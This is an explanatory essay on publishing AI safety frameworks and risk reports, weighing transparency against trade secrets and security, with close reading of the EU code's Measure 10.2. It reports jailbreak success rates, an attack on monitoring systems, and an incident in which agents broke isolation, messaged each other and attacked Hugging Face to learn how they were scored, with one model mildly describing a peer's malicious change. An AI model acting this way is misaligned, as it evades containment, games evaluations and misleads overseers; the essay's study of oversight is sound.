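# Publishing AI safety frameworks and risk reports: public transparency, commercial confidentiality and security

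## Safety frameworks and risk reports: what they contain and who reads them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models, and at what level of risk it will act. Severe risks include a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems on its own. The same companies also write reports on their models, which give test results, explain the company's reasons for going ahead, and describe the safeguards, meaning any measures that lower risk, from training a model to refuse certain requests to guarding it against theft. Companies often write a full version of these documents for some employees, officials or outside experts, and publish a shorter one. People disagree about how much the public version may leave out, because the details that would let an outsider check a company's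 reasoning are often ones that a rival or an attacker would also want.

### What a safety framework contains

Companies give these documents different titles. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the nonprofit SaferAI, lists five more names and divides a good framework into four parts. First, the company identifies the risks, including ones that nobody has listed yet. Second, it decides how much risk it will accept and turns that into measurable thresholds, so that if tests show a model has a certain capability, a certain protection must be in place. Third, it names the protections. Fourth, it settles who makes the decisions and who oversees those people.

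OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

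To assess a model, OpenAI runs automated tests with indicative scores set in advance, and sometimes adds slower studies with human experts. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders receives the results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the decision. Outside experts may advise but have no vote. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of the tests, the results and its reasoning, but reserves the right to redact or summarise "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety".

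### What a report on a model contains

When companies release a model, they usually publish a system card (some call it a model card) that reports test results and describes safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model. For biology, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory know-how, each with a threshold score that would indicate High capability. Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology troubleshooting questions, above the threshold of 31%, which is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. It scored 41.36% on a test of repairing faulty lab protocols, below the threshold of 54%. Three of the four results were above their thresholds when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, and the company treats the model as having High capability as a precaution.

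Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's experts had it attack a widely used browser without hints, and it produced a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, stricter rules for accounts that look risky, and monitors that can stop a task midway. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it was releasing the model because it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI's own framework sets that standard, and OpenAI judges whether it has met it.

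The card also includes results from outside testers. Irregular, a security company, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That seems to conflict with the browser attack, though the two findings may well be consistent, since the targets probably differed. Readers would need to know how each target was protected to tell, but OpenAI, with good reason, withholds product names, detailed configurations and the workings of the exploits to avoid endangering unpatched systems.

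In a risk report, a company argues how large a given risk from its models is and gives the evidence. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic offers to the public and some that only its own staff use. Besides describing tests and safeguards, Anthropic must give its view of the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and explain whether the benefits justify it. "Risk report" is also the general term for reports of this kind. The EU uses the term "model report" for the document that records one model's risks, tests and safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. Companies send model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

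### From voluntary policies to legal duties

Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and OpenAI followed in December, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu were among them. Four more companies joined later, and by March 2025 twelve had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six companies, including Mistral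 AI and Zhipu, that had promised a framework but not published one.

In 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their frameworks. In the EU, independent experts drafted a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, that companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to publishing summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as signatories, along with xAI for the safety chapter only. Meta is not listed. Even so, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary.

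The later argument over redaction was already present in the Seoul text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In paragraph VII, the companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they cannot publish with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The text does not specify who weighs these considerations, so in practice the company decides. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, started from this paragraph to ask who should receive which information.

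### The four readers

A company's own staff see more of these documents than any other readers, and see them first. Anthropic gives the unredacted version of its risk reports to at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted one to all staff with regular clearance. Any of them can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material. People who work on a model every day are well placed to notice errors in what is written about it, or redactions that hide something important, but management and the board decide whether anything changes.

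Regulators, unlike the other readers, can check a document against the law and penalise the company if it falls short. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation.

Outside reviewers are independent of the company and examine its models or reports, often with access to unpublished material. They can test claims that other readers cannot. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewer of a risk report also judges whether the stated reasons for redactions are sound and whether the redacted text matters to any point on which the reviewer disagrees with the company. Reviewers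 may publish their criticism but not the confidential content. Their independence is limited because Anthropic chooses them, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, must approve the choice.

Everyone else gets the public version, including researchers, journalists, investors and businesses that build on the models. Rival companies and criminals can read it too. These readers cannot force companies to do anything, but they can compare what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the totals ranged from 8% to 34%.

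The public can also compare a company's conduct with its promises. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, it could no longer rule out that Astra was at that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then announced tighter security and a pause in internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, but it did not pause all work on the model. Whether this kept the promise is arguable, and outsiders can argue about it because OpenAI published both the framework and the announcement.

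### Trade secrets, information hazards and redactions

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. An unpublished method for training a model can qualify, but anything the company has put in a press release does not. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information, such as instructions for exploiting an unfixed software flaw. Leaking a trade secret mostly harms the company, while spreading hazardous information mostly harms other people, who had no say in the decision to publish.

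A redaction is the removal of a passage from the published version of a document. Companies redact to protect commercial confidentiality and security, and sometimes cite both reasons together. In a note on the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of its safety goals, Anthropic says it made redactions to protect sensitive intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Its policy on risk reports also allows redactions for legal obligations and personal privacy, and commits the company to disclosing each redaction and trying to give a brief reason. A redaction is material if its content would affect a reader's judgement of the report's conclusions. Removing the only test that a model failed would almost certainly be material, while removing an engineer's name hardly ever is.

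Secrets and hazards are mixed in with the rest of the text, so an editor can't cut them out cleanly. For example, one sentence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests (jailbreaks are prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows ordinary readers that the safeguard has become much better but still sometimes fails. Competitors can also see what score to beat, and they learn from the sentence just before it that OpenAI got there with new training techniques for the model itself, which is a hint about where to spend research money.

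An attacker who learns that about one crafted request in twelve gets past the refusals has reason to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. That is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further filters and account monitoring behind the refusals. But it shows why an attacker would read the 8.5% figure differently from a customer.

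The published sentence probably does little damage, because it doesn't show which requests get through. Publishing the successful prompts would help attackers far more than the public, and publishing the training method would do the same for competitors. Without the figures, the claim that Astra refuses "more robustly" would help neither group, but outsiders couldn't tell a safeguard that stops 92% of these attempts from one that stops 60%.

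People disagree about which of these versions a company should publish. Some want companies to publish the evidence, because outsiders have little reason to believe a safety claim they cannot check. Defenders of commercial secrecy answer that a company forced to reveal its methods loses what it paid to develop them, and that the law should protect these methods as it protects other trade secrets. People concerned about security would withhold anything that helps someone bypass a safeguard or steal a model, even if the public could learn a lot from it. Supporters of tiered disclosure would give governments the full text and the public a redacted one.

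## What the EU code asks companies to publish

The EU code's rule on the summaries that signatories publish is a single paragraph, Measure 10.2 of the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The same group proposed a stricter rule the previous winter, and much of the freedom companies now have comes from what the drafters removed from it.

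### The law behind the code

The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, so the Act limits what the code's drafters could reasonably ask for. Article 55 covers models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies four duties in the article, none of which is a duty to publish. Companies must test these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

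Article 53 of the Act does require companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model, as Oliver, Peukert and colleagues noted in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). So the legislators could write a duty to publish when they wanted one, but they wrote none for safety frameworks or risk reports.

Few companies fall under Article 55. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter's chairs wrote, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, that they had assumed 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. Other companies can sign the code, but the safety chapter does not apply to them unless they build a model with systemic risk.

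### Measure 10.2, clause by clause

Signatories publish "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", a condition that determines both whether a company publishes and how much. The drafters did not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company initially decides. They also did not specify whose assessment of the risks counts. If only the company's own assessment counts, publication is almost never necessary, because the company already has the full report. If the assessments of outside researchers and customers also count, publication is necessary quite often.

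The wider reading has some support elsewhere in the chapter. In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues list the steps under Commitment 10, which contains Measure 10.2, among the "governance mitigations" for systemic risk. Publication is thus one of the chapter's ways of reducing risk, so it would be odd if companies hardly ever needed it. According to one of the recitals (introductory clauses that guide interpretation), every measure should also be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating these risks. These passages support a wider reading of "if", which governs whether a company must publish, but they don't help much with "insofar as", which governs how much, since a company could accept that it must publish and still publish two pages.

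The company publishes "a summarised version" of its framework and model reports, plus updates. The code sets no minimum content for the framework summary. The full framework includes, for example, the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk it has reached so far. The company has to justify that estimate, and many outsiders would like to read it, but the company can leave it out of the summary without breaking any explicit rule.

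The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards in place. These are a minimum, because the glossary defines "including" and its grammatical variants as introducing the least that a term requires. The minimum is low enough that a company could probably meet it by writing that its model did better than most experts on virology questions, without giving the score or describing the test.

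The company may then remove material from the summary to avoid undermining its safety and security measures or to protect sensitive commercial information. The first ground covers only material that would undermine those measures, so strictly speaking it does not cover a working recipe for an attack, which is dangerous to publish even if it weakens no safeguard. This hardly matters in practice, because a company can leave the recipe out when it summarises. The commercial ground is wider, because the glossary does not define sensitive commercial information and the measure sets no threshold for how sensitive it must be.

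Readers of a summary also can't see where material has been left out. Black bars in a redacted document show where text is missing and roughly how much, but Measure 10.2 doesn't require companies to mark or explain omissions from a summary. If a published report contains nothing about, say, a model's ability to deceive its testers, the reader can't tell whether the company found nothing, left the finding out for brevity or removed it to protect a secret.

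The two halves of the measure can also conflict. A company might train a model with a new method that makes the model's written reasoning harder for people to follow. Outsiders would want to know, because monitoring that reasoning is one way of catching misbehaviour, but the company would want to keep the method secret. The opening condition favours publishing this information, the commercial ground allows the company to remove it, and the measure has no rule for deciding between them. The company could disclose that the reasoning is harder to follow without revealing the method, which seems a fair compromise, but the measure does not require this.

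### The exemption for similarly safe models

A company does not have to publish a summary of a model report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If all its models meet this condition, it does not have to publish a summary of its framework either.

The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or it must have gone through the code's full risk assessment and the AI Office must have received a report on it. The company must also know well how the reference model works and have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. Under the chapter, a company that built the reference model is assumed to have this knowledge.

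The new model must meet three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different way the model could cause harm. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there is no known difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to make the new model materially more dangerous. Where the company is uncertain, it must allow a safety margin.

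A smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model would usually qualify for the exemption, but a new flagship that clearly beats the old one at finding software flaws would not. The exemption seems a sensible way to save effort, since the public mostly needs to know about models with new capabilities. The weak point, again, is that the company applies the tests itself. It must justify its claim to the AI Office in the model report, but it has no duty to tell the public that it has used the exemption. Someone who finds no summary therefore can't tell whether the model was exempt.

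The exemption can also lapse. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference model or to assess the new model in full and publish whatever that requires. The new model may have been in use for a long time by then.

### What the AI Office receives

A signatory gives the AI Office its unredacted framework and every update to it within five business days of internal approval. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. The company may redact the report only where national security laws that bind it require this, as they might if an American company's tests involved classified information about nuclear weapons. The company may not withhold anything from the AI Office because it is commercially sensitive.

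The report has five parts, set out in Measures 7.1 to 7.5. The table compares them with the minimum for the public summary.

| Part of the model report | What the company tells the AI Office | Minimum for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model (7.1) | Architecture, training method and data in outline; actual and expected uses; versions; the principles the model should follow, with its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before a user writes anything) | None |
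| Reasons for going ahead (7.2) | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable, with safety margins; the conditions under which that case would fail; how the company decided and whether outsiders had a say | None |
| Risk assessment (7.3) | Risk estimates with and without safeguards; all relevant test results and how the company obtained them; at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test | High-level description of the results |
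| Safeguards (7.3) | Every safety and security measure; the limits of the safety measures; how the security measures meet the company's goal | High-level description of the measures |
| Plans (7.3) | How the company means to develop the model over the next six months, in outline | None |
| Outside reports (7.4) | Available reports by independent testers and security reviewers, within existing confidentiality duties; reasons for the choice of tester, or for having none | None |
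| Wider changes in risk (7.5) | For example, new ways of making models more capable, or signs that a model's reasoning has become harder to read | None |

"None" means that the measure lists no minimum for that part. The reasons for going ahead arguably belong in the summary anyway, since a fair summary of a report would normally cover its main argument, but their absence from the minimum is the biggest gap in the table. Test results show what a model can do, but an outsider would most want to check the company's reasons for thinking that is acceptable.

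Samwald and colleagues evidently thought it important for officials to see a company's reasons for going ahead. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver its model report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for going ahead and describe the wider changes in risk, but the test results can wait for the full report. The public may get the test results without ever seeing the reasons.

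Outsiders also don't see the random samples, which the drafters asked for so that someone other than the company could interpret the test results. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because it refused to answer, or because the testing software broke, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. Officials can look at the samples and ask for more, while readers of the summary have to trust the company's account.

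The AI Office also gets later versions of the report. A company must update its report when something, such as a serious incident, materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also do so at least every six months, with some exceptions. Measure 10.2 covers these updates too, so the public may learn of an incident through a revised summary. The incident report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but the company need not publish it. The same is true of the company's regular assessment of its own framework, which records any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them.

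The company must provide more information on request, including a detailed description of the model's architecture, and it keeps this documentation for at least ten years after release.

Officials are not free to pass on everything that companies send them. Samwald and colleagues state in a recital that information sent to the AI Office under the chapter falls under Article 78 of the AI Act. According to the third draft, that article requires anyone who receives such information to respect its confidentiality, especially that of trade secrets and intellectual property, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. An official who thought a published summary was misleading could raise this with the company, but probably couldn't release an omitted passage that contained a trade secret. Independent testers have slightly more freedom, because under Measure 7.4 they keep control over the publication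 of their own findings, subject to the confidentiality they have agreed to. Some details that the company leaves out may therefore reach the public through them.

### How the rule changed from draft to draft

The first draft, of November 2024, was the most demanding. It would have required companies to publish their frameworks and their reports on each model, with enough scientific detail in the reports for an independent reader to assess the methods. Companies could redact information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The commercial test came almost word for word from the promises companies made in Seoul six months earlier. The drafters were already unsure about the burden, and asked for comments on how heavy it would be for companies that published system cards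 anyway.

In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert and colleagues kept the duty to publish frameworks and model reports, now called Commitment 21, but let companies publish "similar documents", such as system cards, instead. They wrote that they had revised the commitment because providers found publishing model reports overly burdensome and beyond what the AI Act requires, and that they had eased it by allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information where the benefit to society was minimal. This explanation is a bit puzzling, because the first draft had already allowed commercial redactions under much the same test. The real concession was accepting system cards, which companies were mostly publishing already.

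The drafters also proposed deadlines for Commitment 21, which they called potential key performance indicators and warned might change. A company would publish a new version of its framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office. It had to send the new version within five business days of approving it, so the public would see it within about four weeks of approval. The company would publish model reports, or documents summarising them, within five days of a model's release on the EU market.

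Under Measure 12.7, public copies of a framework or model report could not describe the model's protection against theft in enough detail to undermine it. Companies had little reason to object to this limit, which covered only security measures such as access controls and encryption. Commitment 21 separately allowed redactions for safety measures, such as filters on what a model will answer.

The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). By then the drafters had received 336 submissions on the second draft. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they removed the performance indicators throughout the code, along with the proposed deadlines for publication. They noted in the section on companies' internal responsibilities that some readers had mistaken the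 indicators for binding rules.

The third draft also introduced a necessity condition. Under its Commitment II.16, companies would publish information relevant to the public's understanding of systemic risks "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation". Because "enable" implies helping someone else do something, the phrase pointed fairly clearly to assessment by outsiders. The drafters removed "enable" and the mention of public understanding from the final version, so readers of Measure 10.2 now have to work out whose assessment it means.

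When the final chapter came out four months later, three things from the second draft had gone.

- **The documents themselves.** Companies now publish a summary of the framework, where the second draft had asked for the framework with redactions. For model reports the change is smaller, since the second draft already accepted system cards. In fact the final minimum, risk results and safeguards, closely matches what the second draft had given as an example of a suitable system card.
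- **The balancing test.** Under the second draft, a company that wanted to withhold a commercial secret had to consider what the public would lose. Now it only has to consider whether the information is commercially sensitive.
- **The deadlines.** The AI Office still has fixed dates and the public has none. Because companies must update reports on their most capable models about every six months, a company that published slowly enough could release a summary of a report it had already replaced.

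The balancing test was probably the greatest loss. It might not have changed many decisions, because it was vague and companies would have applied it themselves. But critics could have argued that a particular omission harmed the public more than it helped the company, and the company would have had to address that comparison. Under the final text, the company can reply that the information was sensitive, which is usually true.

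### Who decides what is necessary

One objection to the final rule is that companies decide what the public needs to know. They have commercial reasons to conclude that the public needs to know little, and only the company and the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report.

Before the code was final, some critics saw it moving toward less publication. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment from a company that hosts openly available AI models, said the third draft weakened transparency overall and argued that stronger public disclosure would do far more for safety and fair competition. CAIDP, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the draft was moving away from the spirit of the AI Act. Both were mainly concerned with the separate transparency rules for all general-purpose models, under which much of the information goes only to authorities. Their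 complaints show that the narrowing of publication went beyond the safety chapter, but are not direct evidence about Measure 10.2.

The main reply is that the code exists to help companies meet duties the Act already imposes, and the Act doesn't order them to publish frameworks or model reports. Providers made this argument to the drafters, and the text of Article 55 gave them some support. The chairs later mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in the drafting without specifying them. If the lack of a publication duty was one of these constraints, it would explain the opening condition of Measure 10.2. Article 55 obliges companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the drafters could ask for publication as a way to do that, but it was much harder to ask for it for its own sake.

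This reply justifies the necessity condition better than it justifies the missing deadline or the permission to remove commercially sensitive passages. If publication is necessary to assess or reduce a risk, its legal basis is the same whether it happens within five days or five months, and a deadline would have added little to the burden. The Act's silence also doesn't explain why a company may remove a necessary passage just because it is commercially sensitive. Companies have separate arguments for that, based on the value of trade secrets.

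The company's judgement is also somewhat more constrained than the objection suggests. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of their key risk management decisions and explain them to the AI Office if asked. The glossary counts public transparency as a mitigation, so a decision to publish little or nothing is arguably one of these decisions. The AI Office could ask for the company's reasons and compare the summary with the full report, but no rule requires it to, and the public wouldn't necessarily hear what it found.

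### Signatories and enforcement

By September 2026 the European Commission had listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Mistral AI, Cohere and IBM. xAI signed only the safety chapter, but that chapter contains Measure 10.2, so xAI has the same publication duties as the others. Meta refused to sign, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta still has to comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU, but it can do so by other means, in which case it doesn't have to publish even a summary.

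The rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin to enforce them a year later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, get access to models and recall them from the market. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

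These powers affect publication only indirectly. They enforce the Act, so a company that assessed its model properly but published a thin summary would fall short of the code without clearly breaking the law. It would risk losing the advantage of having signed. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that ignored one of the code's measures would presumably have to show in some other way that it met the duty behind that measure, though for publication it could answer that there is no such duty. Even following the code in full is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the chapter's objectives.

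The Commission has better tools than fines for this purpose. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently, and they could agree there on what a summary should contain. The AI Office can also issue guidance on the Act. Under one of the recitals, signatories read the chapter in accordance with such guidance, so officials could define "necessary" without rewriting the code. The Commission published guidelines alongside the code, but those deal with key concepts about general-purpose models.

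In their statement on the final chapter, the chairs urged the AI Office to keep issuing compliance guidance. They also wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. Finding out what a company left out of a summary requires comparing it with the full report, and under the confidentiality rules hardly anyone outside the AI Office can do that.

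## The case for publishing the evidence

Under the EU code, a company can publish a summary and leave out the evidence behind it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) is the fullest recent argument for publishing that evidence. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra had helped METR investigate a hacking incident at OpenAI, and METR published that investigation a month before the essay.

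Cotra discusses loss of control, meaning AI systems that undermine human oversight or seize power. OpenAI could compare Astra's virology score with an expert's, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model would turn against the people running it. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether a high score means that the model behaves well or that training taught it to game the tests. Forecasts are also unreliable, because AI might suddenly start speeding up its own development, and a risk estimate could then be out of date within months.

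For this reason Cotra thinks much of the current talk about auditing AI companies is premature. An auditor checks claims against a standard, but there is no agreed standard for AI companies, their claims are mostly too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would rather have companies and outside investigators produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could check the difficult judgement calls.

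This step of the argument is strong, even for a regulator with excellent staff. People have reason to accept an expert's verdict without seeing the evidence when similar verdicts have turned out right, but nobody has such a record on loss of control. The argument is weaker for biology and cybersecurity, where the tests are better established and the details are more dangerous to publish.

### Who would use the evidence

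AI companies would be among the main users of the evidence their rivals publish. According to Cotra, they learn about each other's safety work mostly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Companies have tried it and found it very difficult. Their researchers read each other's system cards and risk reports to learn, for example, how others monitor their models, but rarely find enough detail to copy a method and test it on their own systems. Without some way to share such details, it is hard to see how the industry could agree on common standards.

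That gives companies a reason to publish as a group but not individually, because each company gains from what its rivals publish whether or not it publishes anything itself. This part of the argument therefore supports requiring all of them to publish better than it supports asking them to do so voluntarily.

Cotra also wants scientists from outside the companies to take part. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they stand to gain much less than employees do from moving fast, so they would probably weigh speed against safety differently. Outsiders have their own incentives too, and someone who has built a reputation on warning about AI may be slow to accept reassuring results. But their biases differ from the companies', and published evidence lets each side check the other.

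Publishing outside reviewers' evidence and methods would also make the reviewers much easier to assess. If a reviewer reports only a verdict, readers cannot tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient. This matters because companies generally choose who reviews them.

### METR's report on the Hugging Face incident

Cotra's example is the investigation of the OpenAI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the exercises were scored. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation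 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The investigators' appendix on methods shows what publication adds. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. To find out how much was missing, they took random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they found the sender of three. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample, put the coverage at roughly 30%, and then supplied more transcripts. With about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators could trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. If they had stopped at the first batch and published only their conclusions, no reader could have known that most of the relevant activity was missing.

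The report also helps readers judge the reviewers' independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could redact anything that wasn't already public.

Cotra concedes that limited staff time and redactions for intellectual property make full openness impossible. The investigators described their methods but did not share their code or the prompts they gave to the AI agents that did most of the analysis. OpenAI also capped quotations of the agents' raw reasoning at thirty. The investigators' private report had more than a hundred, some of which they had to paraphrase for the public.

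Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Readers still can't check a few of their judgement calls. For example, they estimated that technical resets had wiped out 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the message board, then decided this was too high and settled on 3–4% of the agents' activity. Their reasons for lowering the estimate are redacted. The change matters little because both figures are small, but readers were supposed to be able to examine decisions like this.

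Cotra writes that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine". That seems too generous, since the reader has only thirty raw quotations and Cotra had the transcripts. Access to the transcripts matters because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, and about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that same model. In one case it described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code so mildly that the investigators called the analysis substantially misleading. They found no lies in the model's analysis, but could not rule them out. A reader would need the full transcripts to repeat the analysis with another company's model.

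### Values that compete with transparency

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made a broader case for disclosure in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. To show how little companies were disclosing, they cited a 2024 index in which 14 developers averaged 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them. They thought policy should often favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology and governments have limited resources. They accepted that in some cases only an agency or a trusted auditor should see the material.

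They name five values that people often set against transparency, and answer each in turn.

- **Privacy.** Most of the information in question isn't about individuals. Training data and detailed records of how people use a model are possible exceptions.
- **Security.** Companies can describe risks in general terms without weakening their defences. They should handle specific flaws carefully and first warn whoever can fix them. Experience in computer security, the report adds, strongly suggests that obscurity will not protect AI systems.
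- **Trade secrets.** Publishing what competitors already know costs a company little or nothing. More sensitive material can go to the government, if the government can keep it safe.
- **Freedom of expression.** The US constitution limits the government's power to force anyone to speak. Courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden isn't excessive.
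- **Innovation.** Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so sharing it is fairly cheap. Governments can reduce the cost further by avoiding duplicate reports.

These answers depend on a claim about the AI industry in 2025. In economics, two goals are at the Pareto frontier when nobody can get more of one without giving up some of the other. Bommasani and colleagues strongly believed that AI companies had not reached that point and so could be more open while giving up little or nothing else. That was plausible when companies published so little. The claim is less helpful for deciding what to do once the easy disclosures have been made, and Cotra's proposal goes well beyond those.

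The answer on trade secrets works for information that rivals already have, but Cotra wants rivals to learn things they don't know, in enough detail to copy them. Sometimes publishing won't hurt the company commercially, because customers don't necessarily pay for a good way of catching misbehaving agents. At other times the safety method will reveal how the model was trained, and then the California argument doesn't help the case for public disclosure.

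The answer on free expression fits Cotra's view better. A test result is a fact, while a company's opinion that its remaining risk is acceptable is a judgement, so an American law that requires companies to publish evidence is probably easier to defend on free-expression grounds than one that requires them to publish conclusions.

Bommasani and colleagues also discuss "transparency washing", scholars' term for pursuing openness without changing anything of substance. A company could publish hundreds of pages, receive praise for it, and carry on as before. To prevent this, they recommend clear standards, a plan for using the information, and public disclosure so that journalists, researchers and governments can all act on it. They acknowledge that disclosure doesn't repair harm or guarantee that anyone answers for it. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* argues more modestly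 that if society can't hold companies to their safety commitments, it would be good if it at least understood the coming risks.

### Candour

A safety team that expects the public, or a plaintiff's lawyer, to read its report may leave out a worrying but uncertain observation. If it does, even the company's own managers learn less.

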